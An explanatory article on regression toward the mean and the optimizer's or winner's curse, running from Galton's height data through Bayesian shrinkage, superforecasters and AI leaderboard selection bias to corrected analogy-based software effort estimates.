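# Regression toward the mean in prediction: the errors it causes and whether correcting for it improves accuracy

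## What is regression toward the mean, and when does it cause prediction errors?

Regression toward the mean occurs when cases chosen for their extreme values on one measure are, on average, less extreme on another measure that is imperfectly correlated with the first. For example, students with the top marks in one exam do somewhat worse, on average, in the next, and students with the bottom marks do somewhat better. The two measures may be the same quantity at two times, such as a firm's profit this year and next, or two different quantities, such as a forecast and a result.

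Because of regression toward the mean, a prediction that carries an extreme value over unchanged will on average be too extreme, so the forecaster can know the direction of the error in advance. The usual remedy, called a regression correction, is to move the estimate part of the way toward the mean of a group of comparable cases, called the reference group. The arithmetic behind it dates from the 1880s. More recently, researchers have tested whether the correction makes real forecasts more accurate, most directly on estimates of the effort that software projects need.

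### Galton's heights

Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity, first observed regression toward the mean in sweet peas. He sent seeds of seven sizes to friends around the country, who planted them and returned the crop. The new seeds differed from the average size in the same direction as their parent seeds, but only by about a third as much. Galton then offered prizes for family records to get evidence from humans.

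In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton reported the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The middle height of the population was 68¼ inches. On average, children's heights were two-thirds as far from the middle as their mid-parent heights, so a couple with a mid-parent height 3 inches above the middle could expect children about 2 inches above it.

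At that point Galton still explained regression biologically. He argued that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more distant ancestors, who are so numerous that their average is close to that of the whole population. He thought their contribution diluted that of the parents.

That explanation could not account for what Galton found next. *Co-relations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data* (1888) compared different parts of the same body in about 350 men measured at his London laboratory, with each measurement expressed in units of its own spread. Men who were one unit from the average in height were, on average, only 0.8 units from it in the length of the forearm and hand. Men one unit from the average in forearm were likewise only 0.8 units from it in height. For height and head length the figure was 0.35. Ancestral pull cannot explain this, because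 neither measurement is inherited from the other. Galton now proposed that two measures vary together to the extent that they share causes, and that a single number, the correlation r, captures how closely they do so. In a summary for the journal *Nature*, *Correlations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data* (1889), he described family resemblance as "nothing more than a special case of correlation". The statisticians Bland and Altman (1994), in *Statistic Notes*, likewise conclude from the height data that the phenomenon is statistical, not genetic.

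### The lasting part and the chance part

Imperfect correlation describes regression toward the mean more than it explains it. In *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change*, Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes (1980) call it a tautology to say that imperfect correlation causes regression, since the two are essentially the same fact. A model from the theory of mental tests makes the mechanism easier to see by splitting each observed value into a part that stays the same from one occasion to the next and a chance part that is drawn anew each time.

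Suppose nine shops have weekly sales that average 100 across the group. Three weak shops have a long-run average of 90, three ordinary shops 100, and three strong shops 110. In the first week, luck adds 10 to the sales of one shop of each kind, subtracts 10 from another's, and leaves the third's unchanged.

| Sales in week 1 | Number of shops | Average lasting level | Average luck in week 1 | Expected sales in week 2 |
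|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 110 | +10 | 110 |
| 110 | 2 | 105 | +5 | 105 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 90 | 2 | 95 | −5 | 95 |
| 80 | 1 | 90 | −10 | 90 |

Luck averaged zero across the nine shops, but it was above zero among the shops with high sales. Of the two shops at 110, one is a strong shop that had a normal week and the other is an ordinary shop that had a good one. Anyone who picks shops by their sales is therefore picking partly for luck. If the shops picked this way have ordinary luck in the second week, their average sales will fall.

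In this example half of every shop's distance from the mean survives into the second week, because the lasting part and the chance part vary equally. More generally, when the chance part is independent of the lasting part and of its own earlier values, the correlation between two occasions is

r = variance of the lasting part / (variance of the lasting part + variance of the chance part),

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The chance part need not be an error in measuring. Nesselroade and colleagues point out that the same algebra covers a perfectly measured quantity made up of a permanent trait and a passing state.

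### The best linear prediction

The general rule for predicting one measure from another is

predicted Y = mean of Y + r × (SD of Y / SD of X) × (x − mean of X).

Here X is the known measure, x is its value for the case being predicted, and Y is the measure to predict. SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, which equals the square root of the variance. The correlation between X and Y is r, which ranges from −1 to 1.

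Suppose a firm gives applicants for sales jobs a test with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Yearly sales per employee have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 30, and the correlation between test scores and sales is 0.5. For an applicant who scores 70, the predicted sales are 200 + 0.5 × (30/10) × (70 − 50) = 230. The score is two standard deviations above the test mean, but the prediction is only one standard deviation above the sales mean. A manager who expected sales to be two standard deviations above the mean as well would predict 260, and would overestimate the sales of applicants with that score by 30 on average.

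When X and Y measure the same quantity on two occasions, with the same mean and spread, the rule simplifies to the mean plus r times X's distance from the mean. A corrected estimate's shrinkage weight is the share of that distance it keeps. A weight of 1 means no correction, and a weight of 0 means using the group mean. For the shops, the right weight is 0.5.

Whether the formula is "best" depends on how one counts errors. The absolute error is the gap between prediction and result, in the original units. The relative error is the absolute error divided by the actual result. The squared error is the gap multiplied by itself, so large misses count disproportionately. If the applicant above goes on to sell 200, the prediction of 230 has an absolute error of 30, a relative error of 15% and a squared error of 900. The formula gives the lowest average squared error of any straight-line rule, and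 if the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), no other rule does better. It is not guaranteed to give the lowest average absolute or relative error, and the average relative error is biased in favour of low estimates.

For one quantity measured on two occasions with equal spread, r determines how much ignoring regression toward the mean increases a forecaster's average squared error. The table gives the average squared error as a multiple of the variance of the results.

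| Correlation between the occasions | Carry the old value over | Predict the group mean for everyone | Use the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster who uses each old value as the prediction does no better than one who ignores the old values. At 0.9, the correction is still right in principle, but it removes only a twentieth of the squared error, which would be hard to detect in a small sample. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the correlation and the mean. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate both, and when the possible gain is small, small errors in those estimates can eliminate it.

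The average error across a whole population can also hide the problem, because predicting that values will stay the same produces overestimates at the top and underestimates at the bottom, which cancel out. The bias appears when someone looks only at one end, as people do when they pick the best of many options.

### The effect runs backward, and the spread can stay the same

Regression toward the mean appears both forward and backward in time, so it is not a force that acts on cases as time passes. *Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) reports the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured by two fellow students during one practical class. When the first reading was between 55 and 65 beats per minute, the second averaged 66.2, closer to the general mean of about 73. When the second reading was between 55 and 65, the first averaged 65, also closer to the general mean even though it was taken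 earlier.

Galton saw the same pattern in his height data. Bland and Altman report that mid-parents between 70 and 71 inches had children averaging 69.5 inches, and children between 70 and 71 inches had mid-parents averaging 69.0. Most exceptionally tall people have parents of medium height, because such parents are far more common than very tall ones. Over the whole range, Galton's fraction was two-thirds from parent to child and one-third from child to parent. The fractions differ because mid-parents, as averages of two people, vary less than children do. When heights are measured in units of each group's own spread, the two fractions are practically equal, at a little under one half.

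It is tempting to conclude that if the tall have shorter children and the short have taller ones, everyone must end up the same height. Galton put the question himself and answered it with an equation:

v² × p²/2 + f² = p².

The spread of the population, p, was 1.7 inches, meaning that half of all people were within 1.7 inches of the middle. The spread among children of similar mid-parents, f, was 1.5 inches, and the regression fraction, v, was two-thirds. The first term is the variation among children due to differences between their mid-parents, after regression has reduced it, and the second is the new variation among children of similar mid-parents. With Galton's numbers, the left side is 0.64 + 2.25 and the right side is 2.89, so the new generation is as varied as the old. The same is true of the nine shops, where in week 2 there can again be one shop at 120 and one at 80, though they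 are probably different shops.

Professional statisticians have missed this. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), Horace Secrist took data on many firms as proof that competition drives profit rates toward the average. The economist and statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the result was trivial. In a letter quoted in *Regression to the mean*, Hotelling supposes a quantity whose total variance stays constant, and sorts individuals into narrow groups by their values in one year. A year later, the variance among the group averages will have shrunk to about r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between the two years' values. If r is 0.5, the variance among the group averages falls to about a quarter, although the variance among individuals hasn't changed.

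### Mistaking regression for the effect of an intervention

One error is to ignore regression toward the mean when predicting, such as by expecting a record year to repeat itself. Another, the regression fallacy, is to notice the return toward the mean and credit it to whatever happened in between. A forecaster can make the first error without making the second.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encountered the fallacy while teaching flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. One instructor objected that cadets usually did worse after being praised for a good manoeuvre and better after being shouted at for a bad one. The observation was probably accurate, but instructors praise the best performances and shout at the worst, and after either one cadets would perform closer to their average even if the instructor said nothing.

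In *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, Senn (2011) simulated the diastolic blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The mean was near 90 mmHg both times, and the correlation was just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people were above 95 mmHg, a common threshold for high blood pressure. A trial would typically follow up only those 285, leaving out people who moved from normal to high. The average of the 285 fell by more than 2 mmHg, which a trial could mistake for an effect of treatment. The formula predicts a fall of about that size, because the group starts roughly 10 mmHg above the mean and should lose a little over a fifth of that distance.

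Public policy provides many real examples. Councils tend to install better street lighting where crime is worst, and crime then falls. Bland cites Paul Marchant's comparison of burglaries in 124 areas over successive years. Burglaries fell by an average of 71 in areas that started above the mean and rose by an average of 5.9 in areas that started low. Any measure aimed at the worst areas would have looked like a success. A control group chosen at random from the same extreme cases solves this problem because, as Kelly and Price (2005) note, regression affects treated and untreated cases alike.

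### A real pull toward a level

Some quantities do have something that draws them back, as a thermostat draws back the temperature of a room. A fall from a peak is no evidence of this. *Mean reversion*, an actuarial paper, observes that a market necessarily falls after a maximum, since a maximum is by definition higher than the values around it. A testable claim needs a model, and the simplest is the autoregressive one set out in MATILDA's *Autoregressive model with displacement*, a page on a university methods site. With one earlier value it reads

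next value = long-run mean + φ × (present value − long-run mean) + a new random shock,

where φ is the fraction of the distance that survives each step.

Over two occasions, this autoregressive process can look exactly like a lasting part plus luck, but a third occasion distinguishes them. Nesselroade and colleagues compare the two for a case that starts 2 units above the mean, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring occasions. Under the autoregressive model, the expected distances from the mean are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. With a fixed lasting part and fresh luck each time, they are 2, 1, 1 and 1, because the luck from the first occasion doesn't carry over and the lasting part stays the same. They argue that people often assume the first pattern because they apply the two-occasion formula repeatedly, as if the cases were selected anew each time.

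The same shrinkage weight applies to the next result in both models, but their predictions differ for longer forecasts. Three periods ahead, the right prediction is half the original distance from the mean in one model and an eighth in the other.

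## Why do projects and forecasts chosen for extreme values disappoint?

A company with several possible projects will usually estimate what each one is worth and start the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, so that overestimates and underestimates balance out across all the projects, the company will tend to get less than it expected. This is because a project is more likely to have the highest estimate if the analysts have overestimated it.

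Decision analysts call this expected shortfall the optimizer's curse, a term James Smith and Robert Winkler coined in 2006. Choosing the lowest value can cause a similar problem. A client who gives a contract to the lowest bidder tends to pick a builder who has underestimated the costs, which is an example of the winner's curse. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the two curses have a similar mathematical structure, and researchers who study AI models often call both the winner's curse.

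### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since the option with that estimate is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

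The highest of the three estimates falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the winner looks better than it is. Yet each option's estimate is unbiased. Each option wins a third of the time, and its estimate averages 0.85 when it wins and −0.42 when it loses. Over all occasions these average to zero, but the chooser acts only on the winning estimates.

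Picking the option with the highest estimate does no harm here, because the options are equally good. When options differ in value, it is usually much better than picking at random. Gelman describes the problem as an overly optimistic forecast of the result rather than a bad decision.

### What determines the size of the shortfall

Now suppose a company chooses the project with the highest estimated value out of ten. The projects' true values vary around an average with a standard deviation of $1 million, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of $1 million. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the estimates is about $1.41 million. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the highest estimate about $2.18 million above the average project. Only half the variance in the estimates comes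 from real differences between projects, so the right shrinkage weight is 0.5, and the chosen project is really worth about $1.09 million more than average, half the estimated margin. With perfect estimates, the company would have chosen the best of the ten, worth on average $1.54 million more than the average project.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give general formulas as part of a study of AI systems that revise their own instructions. With independent errors, they reduce to

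winner's expected estimate = m + k × √(T² + N²)

expected shortfall = k × N² / √(T² + N²).

Here m is the mean of the true values, T is their standard deviation, and N is the standard deviation of the errors (the noise). k is the average value of the highest draw when one number is drawn from a standard normal distribution for each option. It is 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table applies the formulas with m set to zero.

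| Options | SD of true values | SD of errors | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 |

Going from ten options to a hundred raises the shortfall by about 60%, while doubling the noise multiplies it by two and a half. Larger true differences between the options reduce the shortfall, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one.

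Smith and Winkler simulated the effect of true differences with three options at evenly spaced true values. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in their original figures. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. When they are two standard deviations apart, the chooser is right 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21, not 0.05. Disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly as true differences grow than the 2006 paper suggested.

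All these figures assume independent errors. If every project's estimate relies on the same optimistic oil price forecast, that shared error raises all the estimates equally, so it doesn't affect which project the company picks. It will disappoint the company whichever project that is. For options of equal true value, a correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies the shortfall due to selection by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

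### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a statement of what values such options usually have. Suppose the true value μ of an option comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance T², and the estimate V equals μ plus a normal error with variance N². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible μ by the probability of getting the estimate V if that μ were true. The result is proportional to

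exp[ −(μ − m)² / 2T² − (V − μ)² / 2N² ].

As a function of μ this is another bell curve, and its mean lies at its peak. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, so (μ − m)/T² = (V − μ)/N². Solving for μ gives

corrected estimate = m + w × (V − m), where w = T² / (T² + N²).

This is the regression correction for two measurements of the same quantity, with the shrinkage weight w in place of r. For the ten projects, w is 0.5, so the correction reduces the winning estimate from $2.18 million above average to $1.09 million above average, which matches the average true value of such winners.

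The correction formula can undo the effect of choosing among options even though it has no term for the number of options. Raw estimates are unbiased for a given true value, so if analysts could estimate the same project many times, their errors would cancel. A chooser, however, knows the estimates but not the true values. The corrected estimate is right on average among all options with the same raw estimate. Once the chooser has taken the estimates into account, knowing which is highest adds no information about that option's true value, so selecting it introduces no further bias.

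When all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, the correction moves each of them the same fraction of the way toward the same mean. Their order stays the same, so the company picks the same project but expects less from it. The correction can still change whether the company should pick any project at all. Hu and Tang derive a threshold for changes to a working system, where a change should be adopted only if its corrected gain is above zero. If proposed changes make the system 2 points worse on average, and true effects vary as much as the noise does, a change needs a measured gain of more than 2 points.

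When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking of the options can change too. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post by lukeprog on the forum LessWrong, imagines ten closed boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes actually hold 45 coins each, so someone who chose the box marked 60 would get five fewer coins than someone who chose the box marked 50.

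The chooser can use the formula to pick the right box without opening any. The errors on the noisy labels have a standard deviation of about 8 coins. Suppose the chooser believes that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The shrinkage weight for a noisy label is then about 0.27, and the estimate of 60 falls to 49. The exact label needs no correction, so the box with 50 coins now ranks first.

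### The unknown prior

If the chooser had believed that the contents vary with a standard deviation of 8 coins rather than 5, the estimate of 60 would have fallen only to 52, and the noisy box would still have ranked first. The choice therefore depends on the standard deviation, which the chooser may have no good way of knowing.

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* questioned its correction. One could not see which prior to use. Another pointed out that the corrected values still depend on someone's judgement of what is typical and how noisy the estimates are, so the correction might only hide old mistakes. A third accepted that the method works when all options have the same true value, but doubted that it helps in a typical case.

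The objection is strongest when the estimates are very noisy. The post mentions Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faced with an analysis that assigns enormous value to work on existential risks from AI. Suppose charities typically achieve 10 units of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 10, and a speculative analysis arrives at 1,000, with a standard error of about 1,000. The corrected estimate is 10.1. The analysis has barely changed the estimate, so two people with different priors will disagree nearly as much after reading it as before.

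Leaving the estimates alone also requires a strong belief about the options, because a shrinkage weight of 1 is correct only if the errors are negligible compared with the true differences. The practical question is whether one can get a reasonable prior from data.

Forecasters can estimate the weight from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. If ten estimates have a variance of 2, and repeated measurements suggest that noise accounts for half of it, the weight is about 0.5. James–Stein estimation, a classic method for correcting many estimates at once, uses a similar idea. With only three options, though, the estimate of the variance is very imprecise.

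Hu and Tang tested this approach on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and they scored each one on a small selection set and on 600 separate items, which gave a good approximation of its true quality. With 16 selection items, the version that scored highest on them had a real lead over its round's average of 1 to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Shrinking the measured leads by a weight estimated from the data reduced their average error from 5.0 points to 0.6. The weights estimated from single runs were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

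A prior can also come from earlier cases. Hu and Tang took one from a pilot study and used it to predict how much the gains from the first accepted changes in new runs would be overstated. With 16 items, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the actual overstatement averaged 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were much less accurate. On one task, the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the actual figure was 12.9. Over whole runs, a decision rule based on the prior did no better than accepting any version that scored higher. The runs reused the same selection items in each round, so a version that had won by luck kept its inflated score, and later versions had to beat that score. Hu and Tang suggest that this may already act as a threshold.

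Other corrections need no prior. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) devised one for benchmarks, which rank AI models by their average score on a set of tasks. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, rank the models again, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale down the average excess, because small samples are noisier, to estimate how much luck inflates the top score on the full set.

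Xu and colleagues tested the correction by picking the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average bias in the leader's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it cut the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score (the square root of the average squared error) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because the correction removes the predictable part of the error but leaves most of the rest. They warn that it may overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise.

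The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on data not used to choose it. This requires no assumption about the prior, but it does require extra data, and it works only if the error shows up in that data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a simple model is accurate on past cases, and analysts use separate data to choose a treatment and to evaluate it, yet the treatment with the best prediction achieves nothing. There are few past cases in that treatment's range, so a large error there hardly affects the model's overall accuracy.

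### Top forecasters a year later

People chosen for their track records should disappoint in the same way, to the extent that luck contributed to their scores. The best-known test comes from a tournament in forecasting world events that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. After the first year, the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing groups, put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 "superforecasters", into five elite teams.

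Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reasoned that the superforecasters would do worse in the second year if their earlier success had been luck. They found "no evidence of Year 2 regression to the mean". They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For forecasts made in a question's first week, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the second year, ordinary teams 0.38 to 0.40, and individuals working alone 0.42 to 0.46.

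The design could not separate lasting skill from the benefit of the new teams. Every superforecaster joined an elite team, and the tournament had already shown that teamwork improves accuracy. Better teammates could have raised their scores enough to offset the drop expected as their good luck faded. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have had to leave a random half of the top scorers where they were. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's 2015 follow-up, reports that superforecasters' scores did not regress toward the mean in either of two successive years, and concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

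Other figures from the project do point to some regression. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, drawing on Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next across all forecasters. So a forecaster who was two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 better the next, a substantial fall that still leaves a large lasting advantage. The first year's scores covered 85 questions, enough for much of the luck to average out.

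About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which an AI Impacts blog post calls "some regression to the mean". If scores followed a bell curve with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay there the next year. The actual rate was higher either because the title was easier to keep than to win, or because the elite teams and their members' extra commitment held scores up.

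### AI models picked from many variants

AI developers often produce several variants of a model and release the one that scores best. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site scores each model from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some developers publish only their best result.

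To see how much luck alone could change a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. They were right, but picking the highest of several noisy scores still tends to give an inflated one. The margins were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average.

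The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing inflates scores. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as inflation. In Singh and colleagues' model, variants can differ in true skill, so some of the gain from picking the best would be genuine improvement.

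LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in, and planned to label some scores "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes do reduce the bias, but if the old votes still count, halving it takes as many new votes as old ones.

A developer can gain from luck without any private testing by publicly entering near-copies of one model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the "lottery ticket" effect and propose a rule against it. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and if the votes contradict that ranking, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their scores. For example, if a developer enters two identical copies, ranks A above B, and B outscores A by luck, both receive A's score, so the second copy gives the developer no advantage.

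Selection also distorts comparisons between developers who make different numbers of attempts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates a system whose developers report the best of several versions, using the same data to choose the version and to score it. The reported score was too high by 1.5 percentage points with three versions and by 4.0 points with fifty. A developer who tried more versions would therefore appear to have the better system even if both systems were equally good.

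Choosing the best of several similar variants inflates its score less than choosing among independent ones, because similar variants share much of their luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants warrant the same statistical caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores correlate. That correlation is easy to misjudge. In one family of models, it was 0.90 when all test questions were pooled, but only 0.46 for the average score that determined the ranking. The two figures differed because a small mathematics test had little weight in the pool but produced most of the chance variation in the average. If the variants are equally good, choosing the best one inflates its score more than twice as much at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.90.

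On many leaderboards, the leads are so small that luck could explain them. Xu and colleagues applied their correction to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software tasks. Two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the leader's correction was 3.86 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to rule out chance, even assuming that each developer had tested only one variant.

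## How does regression affect estimates taken from similar past projects?

In estimation by analogy, a company bases its estimate for a new software project on how much work similar projects took. *Software Effort Estimation by Analogy and "Regression Toward the Mean"* (Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg, 2003) cites a 1992 survey of nearly 600 organisations, which found that this was the most common method in the software industry. The estimator chooses past projects because they resemble the new one, regardless of their results, so the optimizer's curse doesn't arise. But some of the chosen projects will have been unusually fast or slow, and the new project probably won't be as extreme.

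### From similar projects to an estimate

*LSA-X* (Phannachitta, Monden and colleagues, 2016) divides estimation from similar past projects into four stages: retrieve the most similar finished projects, reuse their results, adjust those results to suit the new project, and add the new project to the records when it is done. The first three stages produce the estimate.

1. Describe the new project by features that the estimator knows before work starts, such as the programming language, the type of system and the expected size. The usual unit of size is the function point, which counts what the software does for its users.
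2. Measure how far each past project is from the new one. The standard measure is Euclidean distance: take the difference on each feature, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. Estimators usually put all features on a common scale first, because otherwise a gap of 50 function points would swamp a gap of five people in team size.
3. Pick the closest analogue, or the closest two or three.
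4. Divide each analogue's effort by its size to get its hours per function point, average the results, and multiply by the size of the new project.

If the most similar past project took 10 hours per function point and the new project has 80 function points, the estimate is 800 hours. Researchers often call hours per function point "productivity", although a higher figure means slower work.

The distance rule can be simple. For one set of projects, Jørgensen and colleagues took the project closest in size among those built with the same development tools. Lavazza, Morasca and Robiolo (2012), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Effort Prediction Models Based on Functional Size Measures*, used the two projects closest in size, and more when there was a tie. For example, one of their projects had 110 function points. The closest project differed by one point and the next two by three points each,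 so they averaged all three.

Even the averaging in step 4 can be done in two ways. Suppose one analogue took 500 hours for 100 function points and another took 6,000 hours for 400. The average of their hours per function point is 10, but their total effort divided by their total size is 13. Phannachitta and colleagues present both calculations as if they were equivalent. The results are the same when the analogues are the same size or took the same number of hours per function point, but here the estimates for a project of 80 function points would be 800 and 1,040 hours.

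### Why an extreme analogue misleads

Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a company that has finished 81 similar projects, which took an average of 17.5 hours per function point. The three projects most similar to a new one averaged only 5.7. For a new project of 200 function points, the estimate is 1,140 hours based on those three projects and 3,500 hours based on all 81.

The three analogues may have been fast partly because of features the new project shares, such as a simple design. They were probably also lucky. Perhaps nobody fell ill, no key developer left, and the client didn't change its mind halfway through. The new project's luck will be ordinary on average.

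Luck is only one reason to expect a less extreme result. An analogue might have been fast because its team had built almost the same system before. The same team would have that advantage again, but a different team might not. For this purpose, the "chance part" of an analogue's result includes the effects of anything that the new project doesn't share and the records don't show.

The better analogues have predicted results in the past, the more of their speed the estimator should expect the new project to repeat. The estimator should use 5.7 hours per function point if analogues have been almost exactly right, and 17.5 if their figures have had no relation to those of the projects they were meant to predict.

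Underestimates based on fast past projects roughly cancel overestimates based on slow ones, so a company will see the bias only if it sorts its past estimates by how fast the projects behind them were.

### The correction formula

For cases between the two extremes, Jørgensen and colleagues use a formula from a textbook on regression toward the mean, which builds on Galton's work:

adjusted hours per function point = A + (M − A) × (1 − c).

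A is the average hours per function point of the closest analogues, and M is the average for a larger group of similar projects, the reference group. The correlation c measures how closely the analogues' hours per function point have matched the actual results. To calculate it, the estimator treats each finished project in turn as new, finds its closest analogues among the others, and correlates their average hours per function point with the project's actual figure.

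In the example, A is 5.7 and M is 17.5, so M − A is 11.8. If c is 0.5, the adjusted figure is

5.7 + 0.5 × 11.8 = 11.6 hours per function point.

The estimate for 200 function points rises from 1,140 to 2,320 hours. The formula can also be written as M + c × (A − M), which shows that c is the shrinkage weight. *Model tree based adaption strategy for software effort estimation by analogy* (2017), a paper on another way of adjusting analogues, describes the correction as an extension of ordinary scaling by size. The estimator moves the hours per function point toward the mean before multiplying by size.

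*An Empirical Evaluation of Ensemble Adjustment Methods for Analogy-Based Effort Estimation* (Azzeh, Nassif and Minku, 2017) corrects each analogue separately and then averages the results. This gives the same answer as averaging first, because the correction is linear. However, the printed formula multiplies by the size of each analogue instead of the size of the new project, so using it as written would lose the scaling in step 4.

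Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had already proposed the same correction for experts' forecasts in *Intuitive Prediction*. In their example, an expert predicts that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category average 4,000. If there are no records to calculate c from, they suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives a rough estimate of c. If the expert would be right 80% of the time, c is about 0.6, and the forecast falls to 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

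They call this a crude approximation, and it can be far off. If predictions and sales followed a joint normal distribution, judging 80% of pairs correctly would correspond to a correlation of 0.81, and the corrected forecast would be about 10,500.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is a special case of the general rule for linear prediction, which here reads

mean of new projects + c × (SD of new projects / SD of analogue values) × (A − mean of analogue values).

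The general rule reduces to the 2003 formula only if new projects and analogue values have the same mean, M, and the same standard deviation. The means can differ if a company is getting faster. Suppose comparable new projects average 15 hours per function point, while the old ones averaged 17.5. The general rule then gives 15 − 0.5 × 11.8 = 9.1 instead of 11.6. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a correction could in theory allow for such learning, but in practice it is hard to say how much developers have learned.

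The means can also differ without any change over time. In Lavazza and colleagues' data, the projects averaged a speed of 0.40 function points per hour, but their closest analogues averaged 0.34. The two averages covered the same projects in different proportions, because some projects were the closest analogue for several others and some for none.

The formula also assumes a straight-line relation. Hours per function point cannot fall below zero but can go very high, so a few very slow projects can determine most of the correlation. If two such projects are each other's closest analogue, c may be high even though analogues predict poorly for the rest.

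A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates either. If every project took exactly twice as many hours per function point as its closest analogue, c would be 1, and the formula would leave every estimate at half the true figure. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this, so they judge the correction by the errors in the final effort estimates.

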